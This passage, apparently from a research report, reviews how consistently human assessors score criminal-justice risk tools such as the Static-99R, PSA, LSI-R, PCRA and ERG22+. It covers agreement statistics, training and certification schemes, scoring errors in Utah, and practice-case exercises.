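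He fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, in place of COMPAS. He treated the original record as one assessor's scores. To simulate a second assessor, he changed a random share of the inputs, from 0 to 30 per cent in steps of one percentage point. He flipped yes-or-no inputs and shifted numerical ones by a random amount, with a variance of 1, 5 or 10 in different runs. He left race and the age categories unchanged and applied the same level of noise to both groups. He then compared the model's predictions for the two simulated assessors, separately for each group.

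Whether predictions were less reliable for White or non-White defendants depended on the statistic. The ICC for risk scores was almost always lower for White defendants. Cohen's kappa for the high or low label did not differ consistently between the groups when errors were small, but was mostly lower for White defendants when errors were larger. The prevalence-adjusted kappa was lower for non-White defendants.

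For the two kappas the cause is the prevalence problem. When neither assessor is harsher than the other, the two statistics have an exact relationship:

kappa = (prevalence-adjusted kappa − PI²) / (1 − PI²)

PI, the prevalence index, is the share of cases that both call high minus the share that both call low. In the earlier example with few high-risk cases, PI was 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70, so an adjusted kappa of 0.80 corresponds to a kappa of 0.61. The model predicted rearrest for a smaller share of White defendants, so their PI was further from zero and their kappa fell by more. Räz checked this by applying the corrections for prevalence and for a harsher assessor separately, and the prevalence correction accounted for nearly all of the difference.

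The ICC result is harder to explain. Räz only conjectures that the lower average scores of White defendants reduce the ICC. A plausible mechanism is that predicted probabilities bunched near the bottom of the scale differ less from one another, so the same error reduces the ICC more.

Both statistics are informative, and they can show gaps in opposite directions. The lower adjusted kappa for non-White defendants means that the same noise changed more of their labels. Kappa better indicates whether a second assessment would repeat a "high" label, and it was lower for White defendants in most runs with larger errors. Räz recommends that studies report the adjusted kappa and the prevalence index alongside kappa, which would let readers see both gaps.

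The gaps also arose without any prejudice in the scoring. Räz attributes them to differences in the two groups' data, which reflect historical inequality. An agency that found such a gap could not assume that its assessors were treating the groups differently, and it might still have a gap after training them to be perfectly even-handed.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real assessors, and Räz calls the experiments a proof of concept. The data do not include answers to the COMPAS questionnaire. A clerk could look up most of the inputs he changed, and one was the defendant's sex, which assessors are unlikely to get wrong in 30 per cent of cases. The first runs allowed negative numbers of prior offences. When he ruled these out, the pattern remained, although the gap in the adjusted kappa closed as errors increased.

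Above all, the simulation assumed the same noise for both groups, but real assessors probably don't make the same errors with everyone. If some people say less in interviews because they distrust officials, their scores may be noisier, or consistently too high or too low. Räz knew of no field study that had found systematic differences in reliability between such groups, but few studies had tested for them. He suggests measuring the errors on each item in a small sample of cases scored by two real assessors, then simulating those errors in a larger dataset.

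## How agencies standardise scoring: manuals, designated trainers and audits

Few agencies measure the shift, slope and noise in their assessors' scores. Most try to prevent error instead, by defining each item in a manual, training staff to apply the definitions and sometimes checking completed forms. The evidence on these efforts consists mainly of laws, manuals and course outlines, which show what an agency expects of its assessors but not whether two assessors who meet those expectations would give the same person the same score.

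### California's chain of trainers

California's *Sex Offender Punishment, Control, and Containment Act of 2006* created a scheme in criminal law under which the state scores people convicted of sexual offences on a State Authorized Risk Assessment Tool for Sex Offenders (SARATSO). For adult men, the main tool is now the Static-99R, the 2009 revision of the Static-99. Its ten items cover a man's age, whether he has lived with a partner, his criminal record and his victims. An officer can score them from files without an interview.

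The California Penal Code's *Section 290.05* (2023) governs who may score the tool. A committee develops the training programme, with members from the state hospitals, the prisons department, the Attorney General's office and the chief probation officers, and experts in risk assessment teach it. Prisons, state hospitals, probation departments and authorised police forces designate "key persons" to attend, and these people may then train their colleagues if the department authorises it. Only trained people may score the tool, and they must be trained at least every two years.

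Using designated trainers lets a few experts reach staff across a large state cheaply. But a trainer who misreads an item can pass the error on to a whole office, whose staff then agree with one another but all score the item wrongly. Retraining every two years won't correct the error if the same trainer does it. Researchers can test how much this affects scoring by comparing peer-trained with expert-trained staff in scoring exercises.

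The section also lets an agency send a case to experts whom a state review committee retains to monitor scoring, if something in a man's record leads the agency to believe that his score does not reflect his true risk. Guided by research, those experts decide whether to raise or lower his risk level. The procedure can therefore override a score that staff may well have calculated correctly. In Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016), the tool's developers advise against overrides, writing that they substantially reduce the tool's predictive accuracy and that evaluators should report other risk factors beside the score without adjusting it. California's version at least takes the decision away from the officer who knows the man. But the section does not specify how many cases the experts must rescore when monitoring, or how much agreement they should find.

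The 2023 code contains the section as last amended in June 2012. The neighbouring *§ 290.06* of the California Penal Code, updated in January 2026, still relies on it. That provision also limits assessment to people eligible under the tool's official coding rules, so a manual published in Ottawa determines which Californians the state scores. Another provision, which FindLaw publishes in a version current to the same month, gives trained scorers and the monitoring experts access to records. Under *§ 290.04*, the review committee must periodically evaluate its chosen tools and can replace one only by a unanimous vote.

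San Diego County Probation's 2023–24 outline for its *Static-99R* course allots 12 hours. Participants learn to code all ten items, read the coding rules, score men with unusual histories and recognise people whom the tool does not cover. An undated listing from the Chief Probation Officers of California offers a free class in Sacramento, *Static-99 Recertification Training*, for staff due for retraining. The state has also written a manual for the trainers themselves, which takes up 169 pages in a file of California's Commission on State Mandates.

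California's Section 290.05 requires training for the Static-99R but no test, though agencies there may well test their staff anyway. According to the Texas Department of Criminal Justice's *Static 99R* listing for July 2026, staff must complete a two-day online course, which ends with a test, before they may score the tool. Anyone who misses part of the course has to leave it.

California also sets different training rules for its tools for dynamic risk and future violence. Under California Penal Code § 290.09, treatment professionals train once to gain authorisation and then attend updates whenever the training committee requires them. The law therefore fixes a retraining interval for the tool that staff score mostly from records but not for the tools that probably need more interpretation, which is the reverse of what one would expect if skills fade with time.

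### What a definition can settle

The Static-99 manual grew from 15 pages in 2000 (Phenix, Hanson and Thornton, *Coding Rules for the Static-99*) to about 80 in the 2003 edition and more than 100 in the 2016 edition. Harris, Phenix and colleagues (2003) explain in *STATIC-99 Coding Rules* that the tool was passing from researchers to parole and probation officers, and that training those officers had shown which terms needed definitions.

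One was "pseudo-recidivism". Suppose a court convicts a man in 1998 of assaults he committed in the 1970s. In 2002, two more victims read about his possible release and report that he assaulted them in the same decade. The new charges look like reoffending, but he has committed no offence since he was caught. The manual therefore groups them with his most recent sexual offence, the "index offence", to form an "index cluster". Without this rule, an officer might count one set of charges as prior offences and raise the man's score.

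The change from 2003 to 2016 is easiest to follow in item 2, which records whether the man has ever lived with an intimate partner for two years. He scores 1 if he has not and 0 if he has, because research had linked lasting relationships to a lower risk of reoffending. Under the 2003 rules, the two years had to be continuous and with the same adult. Marriages with less than two years of living together and relationships with a partner in prison did not count. Priests and men who had spent most of their lives locked up scored 1, because the original researchers had scored them that way.

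Men who worked away from home, such as on oil rigs, fishing boats, logging camps or military postings, were harder to score. Harris and colleagues left the evaluator to judge whether the relationship looked like "an honest attempt at a long-term committed relationship" or one of convenience, and two careful evaluators could easily disagree. The passage on absences did not mention jail, so an officer had no rule for a man who spent three weeks in jail halfway through the second year.

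WASPC's *Static 99R 2016 Coding Rules*, a set of training slides from the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs, teaches a firmer version of the rule. The quality of the relationship no longer matters, and time on deployment counts towards the two years. A jail sentence of under 31 days does not break the two years, but one of 32 days or more does. The slides' wording does not cover a sentence of exactly 31 days. The two years must also come before the man's release from his index offence.

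One practice case in the slides shows how the rules apply. Mr Smith moved in with his future wife in July 2006 and married her that September. He went to prison after his arrest in February 2008. He returned home on 18 July 2011 and was regularly unfaithful. His wife threw him out on 5 July 2013, and the marriage ended that October. An evaluator asked whether Mr Smith had ever managed a lasting relationship might point to the seven years of marriage or to the infidelity, but neither is relevant under the rules. He scores 1 because the couple lived together for about 19 months before his arrest and for 13 days short of two years after his release.

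The definition is meant to lead everyone who knows the rule and has the dates to the same answer, even though nobody believes that those 13 days changed Mr Smith's risk. Public Safety Canada's manual tells evaluators to follow the rules "even when strict adherence to the coding rules feels silly". This keeps their scores comparable with the published reoffending rates, which come from men whom researchers scored by the same rules.

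Two officers can also score the same man differently because one searched harder for information, and rewording the item would not fix this. Both editions instruct the evaluator to enter 0 when a man's relationship history is unknown, as if he had lived with a partner. An officer who finds out that he never did will enter 1.

Age changed more than any other item. The 2003 manual gave one point to men under 25. The Static-99R uses four age bands:

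| Age at release | Static-99, 2003 rules | Static-99R, 2016 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 to 34 | 0 | 1 |
| 35 to 39 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 59 | 0 | −1 |
| 60 or older | 0 | −3 |

Finer age bands make it more important to agree on which release counts. Suppose a man left prison at 35 after a sexual offence and is due out again at 55 after a non-sexual one. Under the 2003 table, he scored 0 at either age. With the new bands, he scores 0 at 35 and −1 at 55. Under the 2016 manual, assessors use 35, because the tool describes his risk on the day he first had the chance to reoffend. They have to consider the effect of the intervening years separately.

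Training materials can blur such a rule again. For a man with an index cluster and several release dates, the 2016 manual uses his first release from the latest sexual offence in the cluster, while the Washington slides use the last release date of the cluster. If he was released in 2016 from his sentence for the later offence and in 2017 from a sentence for an earlier one discovered afterwards, the two wordings could give different dates, and a birthday between them could change his score.

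The 2016 edition acknowledges "non-trivial changes" that will alter the scores of a small number of men. It strongly recommends retraining for existing users, who might otherwise miss some of the changes. Its authors did not expect to have to recalibrate the reoffending rates. That expectation is plausible if few scores change, but it is not a test result, and shifts too small to affect how a tool ranks people can still change the probabilities it gives.

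### One tool, many local manuals

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates whether someone awaiting trial will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent offence. It has nine factors, mostly about criminal history. Its developers built it on 750,000 cases and validated it on 500,000. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, controls the terms of use, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) helps courts adopt it. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* sets out the tasks a court system must complete before using the tool, including tailoring the scoring manual, drawing up a list of violent offences, writing a quality-assurance policy and training every assessor.

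The violent-offence list matters because some factors concern violence. The researchers who built the PSA used their own definition of a violent offence, which differs from the FBI's and from every state's. According to APPR's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, each jurisdiction must apply this definition to its own statutes, offence by offence, and update the list whenever the state changes its laws. Local staff may also add guidance to the scoring manual.

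These local decisions can give the same person different scores in different places. Suppose that a man has a pending charge and a prior conviction for theft, and that police now arrest him for an offence that one county has put on its violent list and another has left off. The PSA's published weights put a flag for new violent arrest on anyone with four points or more:

| | County that lists the offence | County that does not |
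|---|---|---|
| Current violent offence | 2 | 0 |
| Pending charge | 1 | 1 |
| Prior conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |
| Flag for new violent arrest | Yes | No |

If assessors in both counties followed their own list perfectly, an inter-rater study in either county would find complete agreement. The inconsistency between the lists would show up only if someone scored the same cases under both. Some of it is unavoidable because states define offences such as burglary and assault differently. But anyone comparing the share of defendants flagged in two counties should compare the lists first.

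Assessors take a five- to six-hour course in which they score three fictitious cases on paper. APPR's *PSA Implementation Guides* include a worksheet for those cases and another for real ones, on which an assessor can note the facts before entering them into software. Arnold Ventures requires that software do the arithmetic to prevent adding errors, but the software can't detect when an assessor has misread a criminal record. A jurisdiction that builds its own program must first run 200 test scenarios through it.

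The quality-assurance process is meant to catch those misreadings. A reviewer independently rescores a completed case on a worksheet and compares the two results. Monthly spreadsheets show how often the office as a whole and each officer scored each factor correctly, and coaches work with those who make mistakes. If the score was wrong, staff must correct the record and, where necessary, send a new report to everyone who received the old one. Since a reviewer may share the office's misreadings, APPR also recommends that a neutral outsider with expertise in the tool score randomly selected cases. That addresses the weakness of California's chain of trainers, provided that someone pays for the outsider. APPR strongly encourages jurisdictions to use these review tools but does not require it.

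Arnold Ventures also forbids overriding the PSA score, whereas California lets its experts override Static-99R scores. A judge who disagrees with a PSA score can still decide otherwise, but the score on the report does not change.

APPR's *Accuracy Matters*, a training session on these reviews, recommends them because judges and lawyers soon stop trusting a tool that staff score badly. That is believable, but APPR's guides do not report assessors' accuracy before and after a jurisdiction introduced reviews. Counties that keep the monthly spreadsheets would have that information and could publish it.

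### Setting a pass mark

CSG Justice Center's guidelines for tools that agencies use after conviction propose that every assessor complete at least three practice cases to consensus after training and before they assess real people. Counting the cases in the course itself, the total is four or five. The guidelines also propose that supervisors review cases at least twice a year. They count agreement between assessors in the field as "good" if the assessors agree on 80 per cent of ratings, or if kappa or the ICC reaches 0.60.

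These thresholds are not equivalent. If two officers each rate 10 of the same 100 people as high risk but never choose the same person, they still agree on the 80 people both rate as low risk, which meets the 80 per cent threshold. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. An agency that relied on percentage agreement could report good reliability for officers who never agreed on who was high risk. The PSA's accuracy rates have a similar weakness for any factor that few defendants have, because an assessor who always enters "no" will usually be right.

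The Administrative Office of the US Courts requires federal probation officers to complete training and pass a certification test before they use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), its tool for people under federal supervision. Officers must also renew the certification regularly. Certification is better evidence of skill than a record of attendance because officers have to score the test material correctly, but it doesn't show how well they score real cases in which the interviewee is reluctant, the file contains little information and nobody checks the scores.

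Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them. These systems include those that law enforcement authorities use to assess someone's risk of reoffending. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

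The duty may do little to make assessors score consistently. An agency could choose relevant items and cover a representative population and still have two officers score the same man differently, and the article sets no level of agreement. A short checklist that an officer adds up by hand, like the Static-99R, would probably not count as an AI system under the Act.

### Utah's 97,641 assessments

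Utah had used the LSI-R, from the Level of Service family, since 2000. The tool has 54 items on topics such as work, friends and drug use, and each unfavourable answer adds a point. Its publisher requires users to have graduate courses in testing, training from an approved trainer, or direct supervision by someone who has both.

In *Recidivism Risk Prediction and Prevention Assessment in Utah*, Prince and Butters (2013) set out to test how well the tool predicted reoffending in the state. Their first analysis gave AUCs below those in earlier research, so they checked the data before concluding that the tool predicted poorly. The data eventually covered every assessment from 2000 to September 2013, and they found so many errors that they abandoned the validation.

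| Problem | Share of assessments |
|---|---|
| More than five items blank, which makes the assessment invalid under the publisher's rules | 13.7% |
| Recorded total differs from the sum of the items | 23.7% |
| Unemployment scored without the further points that the manual requires | 41.6% |
| Some other combination of answers that the manual rules out | 15.1% |

The wrong totals came from the department's software. In 2009, the worst year, 45.6 per cent of totals were wrong. The errors stopped after March 2013, when a new version was in use, and nobody identified the cause. Most wrong totals were too high, and 8.5 per cent of all assessments put someone in a higher risk level than the answers justified. Of the 2,086 assessments in the top level, "intensive", 22.3 per cent belonged in a lower one. Assessor training would not have prevented these errors, but running the software on a set of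 test cases like the PSA's 200 scenarios might have caught them within days.

Assessors made the unemployment errors. If a man has no job, the assessor must also mark his work performance and his relations with workmates and bosses as problems, so unemployment adds four points. This looks absurd to an officer who doesn't know the rule, since a man without a job can't have problems with a boss, and the manual doesn't explain that the purpose is to give unemployment more weight. The 41.6 per cent includes forms with the work items left blank, as happened in about 8 per cent of all assessments, so not every case was a wrong answer. Missing the rule can lower a score by up to three points. In Utah, where "high" risk began at 24, a man who should have scored 25 could score 22 and be rated moderate risk.

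Even a correct total could carry a different label in Utah. The state merged two of the publisher's five score levels, together covering 24 to 40, into one called "high". A score of 30 was therefore "moderate" by the publisher's bands but "high" in Utah.

Prince and Butters suspected poor training, and some staff had told the state's legislative auditors that agents had no proper training in the LSI-R and learned it on the job from colleagues and their own reading. This was also peer training, but it did not start with an expert. Some staff and supervisors also doubted that the tool worked, which may have made them less careful. But Prince and Butters did not have approval to interview assessors, so they could not tell whether poor scoring came from not knowing the rules or from something else. One possible cause was the computer form, whose section headings disappeared as the user scrolled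 down, leaving questions such as "Problems in the last year?" with no sign that they were about money.

The evaluators could not correct the old data either. If a form recorded no current drug or alcohol problem but recorded trouble at work because of one, only the assessor knew which answer was wrong. Because they could not correct such errors, the evaluators did not publish their AUCs. The evaluation therefore documents a great deal of bad scoring but does not show how much it harmed prediction. It also covers only one state and one tool, and is more than a decade old.

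Since March 2013, Utah's software has refused forms with impossible combinations of answers, which prevents such errors whatever their cause. When Prince and Butters wrote, it still accepted forms with more than five blanks. California is stricter about missing information. Its Megan's Law website, the state's public register of sex offenders, marks a Static-99 score as "Incomplete" if the scorer lacked information on a risk factor, such as whether the victim was a stranger.

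Such checks catch only answers that are missing or contradict one another. An officer who wrongly records that a man has no criminal friends can still produce a consistent form. Someone else has to score the same case to find that mistake.

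## Scoring exercises: what assessors do with the same practice case

An agency can check many assessors at once by having them all score the same case, either from a written description of a person, called a vignette, or from a recorded interview. A researcher then compares the completed forms. Since the assessors all have the same information, any differences must come from how they interpreted and applied the items. If experts have agreed on a reference score, the researcher can also see who scored the case correctly.

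### One vignette and 167 assessors

Lowenkamp, Holsinger and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised*, ran such an exercise with 167 correctional staff in a large Western state who had just finished three days of training in the LSI-R, the 54-item tool that Utah used. As part of their exam, each of them scored a vignette about one man alone. For each item, they could mark a risk factor as present or absent, circle the item if the vignette gave too little information, or leave it blank.

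Of the 167 assessors, 143 (86 per cent) put the man in the "medium/high" level, 19 in "moderate", 3 in "high" and 2 in "low/moderate". Two assessors picked at random would therefore have given him the same level about 75 per cent of the time. The 75 per cent figure is probably more relevant to a prisoner, who gets one assessor and could easily have got another.

On 47 of the 54 items, at least 82 per cent of the staff gave the same answer. These are the other seven, with the percentage of staff who gave each answer:

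| Item | Risk factor | Not a risk factor | Too little information | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever punished for misconduct in an institution | 15 | 55 | 27 | 3 |
| Financial problems | 66 | 2 | 22 | 10 |
| Reliance on social assistance | 7 | 23 | 57 | 13 |
| Criminal family or spouse | 9 | 51 | 37 | 3 |
| Medical problems from alcohol or drugs | 13 | 56 | 29 | 2 |
| Other signs of an alcohol or drug problem | 72 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
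| Severe interference from emotional problems | 35 | 65 | 0 | 0 |

In the first five rows, the staff disagreed mainly about whether the vignette gave enough information to answer the question. If a case description doesn't mention prison misconduct, one assessor concludes that there was none and another that the answer is unknown. A clearer rule about missing information would probably resolve most of this disagreement. The disagreement also affects the total less than a reader might expect from the percentages, because only a "risk factor" answer adds a point. For social assistance, 93 per cent of the staff added no point, whatever their reason.

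The last row shows a different kind of disagreement. Nobody circled the item, and 97 per cent agreed that emotional problems interfered with the man's life at least moderately. They disagreed about whether the interference was severe, which more information would not necessarily resolve.

Agreement on the four items about the man's attitudes ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, although attitudes are supposed to be among the hardest things to score. The likely reason is that the vignette states the man's views, whereas an officer has to work them out from a conversation with someone who may be guarded or lying. Lowenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a true test would have assessors gather their own information from the same person.

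The exercise also used only one case, so there is no variation between cases from which to calculate an ICC for the total score. The results show that the staff mostly agreed about this man, but not that they could tell him apart from someone at lower risk. No untrained staff scored the vignette for comparison. A careful reader without training might also have noticed that the man had once been fired, an item on which 99 per cent agreed. The staff scored the vignette in an exam at the end of the course, when they were likely to be at their most careful. Lowenkamp and colleagues, however, expected agreement to improve with practice, since the staff had attempted only two assessments before.

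### Federal officers before and after learning a tool

*Training to See Risk* (Oleson, VanBenschoten and colleagues, 2011) came closer to having a comparison group. Federal probation officers judged a case unaided, were taught the PCRA, the federal tool for people under supervision, and then judged the same case again.

After eight hours of online preparation, the officers attended one of four regional meetings in 2010 and 2011. They watched a 24-minute mock intake interview, based on a real case, with a man in his fifties who had a long history of methamphetamine addiction and firearms charges. He now had a job and a stable home, was off drugs, and had a plan for avoiding relapse. The officers also received his presentence report and prison release papers. Trainers told them not to discuss the case until they had handed in their forms.

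On the first day, 1,087 officers chose a risk level using their own judgement. On the second day, after learning the scoring rules and practising on several scenarios, 1,049 officers watched the video again and scored the man with the PCRA. His correct score was 6 on a scale from 0 to 18, which is low/moderate risk.

| Risk level | Own judgement | With the PCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 9% for low and moderate together |
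| Low/moderate | 30% | 91% |
| Moderate | just over 50% | (see "Low") |
| High | 17% | 0% |

Two officers picked at random would have chosen the same level about 38 per cent of the time on the first day and about 83 per cent on the second. Oleson and colleagues used a different statistic, the consensus measure, which is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when half the group chooses one end of the scale and half chooses the other. It rose from 0.66 to 0.93.

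The PCRA's questions may not account for all of this large improvement. On the first day nobody told the officers what the four levels meant, so two officers with the same view of the man's chances could have called it "moderate" and "high". Oleson and colleagues mention this problem. The PCRA comes with cut-off points, so on the second day everyone used the labels in the same way. Defining the levels on the first day might have produced some of the gain, and so might a second viewing of the video. Separating these effects would have required a group of officers who watched the video twice with defined levels but without the tool.

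The increase in accuracy, from 30 to 91 per cent, is harder to interpret. "Correct" here means the risk level that the PCRA's rules produce, so officers who had just learned those rules were bound to do better. Oleson and colleagues also conclude that unaided officers overestimate risk. They suggest that an officer gets into trouble for underrating someone who then commits a serious crime, but faces few consequences for overrating someone who doesn't. That seems plausible, but the exercise compared the officers' judgements with the tool's rating, not with what the man went on to do, so it cannot show which was closer to his real risk. No study that uses practice cases can show this, because none of them predicts an outcome and then checks it.

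### Adding up or weighing up

Child protection agencies have used two kinds of risk tool, and comparing them explains some of the disagreement between assessors. In a consensus-based tool, experts choose the risk factors, and the worker rates each one and then decides on an overall level. In Ontario's version, the worker rated 22 factors from 0 to 4, then used clinical judgement to choose a level from 1 to 5. In an actuarial tool, researchers choose the factors by studying past cases, and a fixed formula turns the worker's answers into a level.

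Baird, Wagner, Healy and Johnson compared three such tools in a 1999 study, which Barber, Trocmé and colleagues describe in *The Reliability and Predictive Validity of Consensus-Based Risk Assessment* (2007). Baird's team took 20 case files from each of four sites and removed the identifying details. They trained three readers at each site, each in one of the tools, and sent copies of each site's files to the other three sites, so every case received four independent ratings.

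The actuarial tool, from Michigan, was much more reliable than the two consensus-based tools, from California and Washington State, whose reliability was well below adequate. Baird's (1997) earlier report on the same project, in *Child Abuse and Neglect*, found that readers who used the Michigan tool gave consistent risk levels to a high percentage of cases. Still, Baird, Wagner and colleagues (2001), in *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services*, report that readers differed in the level they assigned under all three systems.

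The formula is one reason for Michigan's advantage. Two workers who agree on every factor must get the same level from an actuarial tool, but with a consensus-based tool they can still choose different levels. The Michigan tool also had different questions, which may have been easier to score, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Other studies don't give such a clear ranking. Barber and colleagues cite a consensus-based tool in New Jersey with reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.90, and an actuarial tool with a median kappa of 0.66 across 63 files. These studies used different cases and probably different statistics. Baird's comparison is stronger evidence because it applied all three tools to the same files.

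Barber and colleagues also point out that the choice of cases can make any tool look good or bad. Assessors can easily tell a very high-risk family from a very low-risk one, but they find it much harder to sort those in the middle. An exercise should therefore include the full range of risk, which a single vignette never does. Some hospital researchers have used more cases. Barzman, Mossman and colleagues (2012), in *Brief Rating of Aggression by Children and Adolescents (BRACHA)*, had ten intake workers use a 14-item tool for predicting aggression on the ward to score 24 ten-minute videos of young actors playing psychiatric emergency patients. That design has few assessors but enough patients to test whether the scores distinguish one patient from another.

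### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Some researchers compare each assessor's scores with a reference score as well as with other assessors' scores, to catch mistakes that assessors share. Portland State University's *An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* summarises a study that did both. Four trained university students listened to audio recordings of nine interviews and scored them with the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a tool from the same family as the LSI-R. Expert trainers supplied the reference scores.

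The students' agreement with one another was adequate or strong in most sections of the tool, but their accuracy against the experts' scores varied widely. They scored education and employment, and family and marital matters, more consistently. Agreement and accuracy were both lower for procriminal attitudes and companions. In the vignettes, by contrast, attitudes were among the easy items and agreement on companions averaged 95 per cent. Recorded interviews are probably the better guide to how hard these items are, because the listener has to decide what a remark implies, as in a real interview.

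That study involved only four students and nine interviews, but the same pattern appears among working staff. Kennealy, Skeem and Hernandez (2017), in *Does staff see what experts see?*, compared the scores of 78 staff with experts' scores on the California version of the Youth Assessment and Screening Instrument, a tool for young people in trouble with the law. The average ICC between staff and experts was 0.63 for the total score, 0.72 for legal history and 0.52 for procriminal attitudes. Only 59 per cent of the staff scored the tool with "good" accuracy.

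An agency that uses the section scores to choose treatment programmes therefore relies on the part of the form its staff score worst, even if the total is accurate enough for prediction.

The Portland researchers suggest a semi-structured interview, in which every assessor covers the same topics with some freedom in the wording. That would help in the field, where assessors ask different questions and so hear different answers, but it wouldn't have improved agreement among the students, who all listened to the same recording.

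### Why a colleague might teach better than an expert

California's system of designated trainers depends on staff learning from colleagues, and a scoring exercise has tested this kind of teaching. In *Field Reliability of the SAVRY with Juvenile Probation Officers* (Vincent, Guy and colleagues, 2012), 408 juvenile probation officers and social workers scored four standard vignettes as part of their training. They used the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk for Youth (SAVRY), in which the assessor rates a list of factors and then judges the overall risk.

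The probation officers agreed closely with the experts' consensus on the total score and the overall risk rating. Officers trained by a peer master trainer, a colleague with extra preparation for teaching the tool, did better than those trained by an expert.

This is good news for agencies that can't afford to fly in experts. It also suggests that these trainers did not pass on misreadings of their own, which would have pulled their trainees away from the experts' consensus.

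One possible reason is that a colleague knows which documents the local court produces, what their abbreviations mean, and which kinds of cases staff tend to get stuck on. Trainees may also be more willing to admit confusion to someone who does the same job. If these are the reasons, the advantage should carry over to real cases, where local knowledge is even more useful.

Other explanations are less encouraging. Master trainers may have known the practice cases and the experts' answers, and spent more time on the points those cases tested. Their trainees would then do better on the practice cases without scoring real cases any better. Unless trainees were randomly assigned to trainers, the two groups may also have differed from the start. Offices that already had a master trainer may have been better organised, or their staff may have learned the basics from colleagues before the course.

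A fairer test would assign staff to trainers at random and use vignettes that the trainers had never seen. It should also include staff whose trainers are further removed from an expert than a master trainer who learned from one directly. After some years of staff turnover, an agency's trainers may have learned from people who were themselves taught by other trainers, and the SAVRY exercise doesn't show how well their trainees score. Vincent and colleagues ran a second study on real cases, which is a better check on whether good vignette scores last beyond the classroom.

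### Whether experience helps

Kennealy, Skeem and Hernandez found that relatively new staff agreed with the experts more closely than staff with more years of experience did, contrary to Lowenkamp and colleagues' expectation that practice would improve scoring.

One explanation is drift, in which assessors gradually move away from the manual after training. An officer who is never corrected might start to skip the definitions, or to score from a general impression of the person. Another explanation is that newer staff had better training, or had never learned the habits of an older tool. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly rather than once.

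A British study of the Extremism Risk Guidelines (ERG22+) had a different result. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used the tool since 2011 for people convicted of terrorism offences. The assessor rates 22 factors as not present, partly present or strongly present. The factors are grouped under engagement with a cause, intent to cause harm, and capability. For *Inter-rater reliability of the Extremism Risk Guidelines 22+ (ERG 22+)*, Powis, Randhawa-Horne and colleagues (2019) invited all 45 people who had trained in the tool between 2014 and 2016 to score two invented cases, and 33 did. Psychologists who had developed the tool wrote the cases and set the reference scores. Mr G was an extreme right-wing offender, and Mr H was an Islamist extremist.

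The 33 practitioners' agreement with the reference scores averaged a kappa of 0.65 for Mr G and 0.73 for Mr H. Individual kappas ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 for Mr G and from 0.19 to 1.00 for Mr H, so some practitioners matched the reference on every factor and others did only a little better than chance.

Because of this spread, Powis and colleagues compared the 25 experienced practitioners with the other 8. Each experienced practitioner had written at least four ERG22+ assessments and had worked closely with extremist offenders for at least three years.

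| | Mr G: experienced | Mr G: others | Mr H: experienced | Mr H: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average kappa with the reference score | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Lowest and highest kappa | 0.20, 1.00 | 0.17, 0.64 | 0.19, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.90 |
| ICC among the practitioners | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Experience made a large difference for Mr G and none for Mr H. Powis and colleagues suggest that less experienced staff understand right-wing extremists' ideology less well because they rarely meet them, as there are fewer in prison. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on eight people, two cases and a comparison the researchers had not planned. The worst score on Mr H came from an experienced practitioner, as did one of the worst on Mr G.

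The British and Californian results may not conflict, because the studies defined experience differently. In the British study, it meant having done this particular assessment several times and knowing a specialised subject, while in the Californian study it meant years on the job. Knowledge of extremism could help people score extremists, and years of unchecked scoring could still make people careless.

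The practitioners had the most trouble with the intent factors, where the ICC was only 0.18 for Mr G and 0.29 for Mr H. About half gave the most common or expected answer on "harmful end objectives", which concerns whether the person's goals themselves require harm. This factor is easy to confuse with the one before it, "harmful means to an end", which concerns whether the person would do harm to reach a goal. Powis and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and more training time for these factors.

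The prevalence problem again explains part of the low figure for Mr H. The researchers calculated each ICC across one man's factors, so it depends on how much his ratings vary from factor to factor. Average agreement for Mr H was 79 per cent on the intent factors and 82 per cent on engagement, yet the ICC for engagement was higher, at 0.65. For Mr G, agreement on intent was only 59 per cent, so assessors really did disagree about him.

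In a companion exercise, two researchers with over five years' experience of the tool scored 50 real cases. They agreed on about 93 per cent of ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.97 for intent. Powis and colleagues infer that training could bring practitioners closer to this standard. But the researchers' agreement isn't really comparable with the practitioners' agreement on the practice case. The researchers worked from information that an earlier assessor had selected and organised, and their statistic measured agreement across 50 people, who varied far more than the six factors scored for one man.

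None of these exercises retested the same staff a year or two later, so they can't show whether staff need retraining every two years, as California requires, or every year, as the Portland State University summary recommends. An agency could work out its own interval cheaply by giving staff a new practice case every six months, sending a random half on a refresher course after the first year, and seeing when the two groups began to score differently.

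### Rescoring the officers' own forms

Assessors may score more carefully when they know they are being tested. Kennealy (2018), in *Are Pretrial Services Officers Reliable in Rating Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools?*, avoided this problem by using forms that officers had already completed in their normal work. The officers worked for a county agency in a large southwestern state and used the pretrial tool of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which has seven items and a total score from 0 to 9. Kennealy picked five cases at random from each of 21 officers, and 103 had complete files. Two supervisors, one of them the agency's lead trainer for the tool, rescored the cases from the officers' interview notes and the official records.

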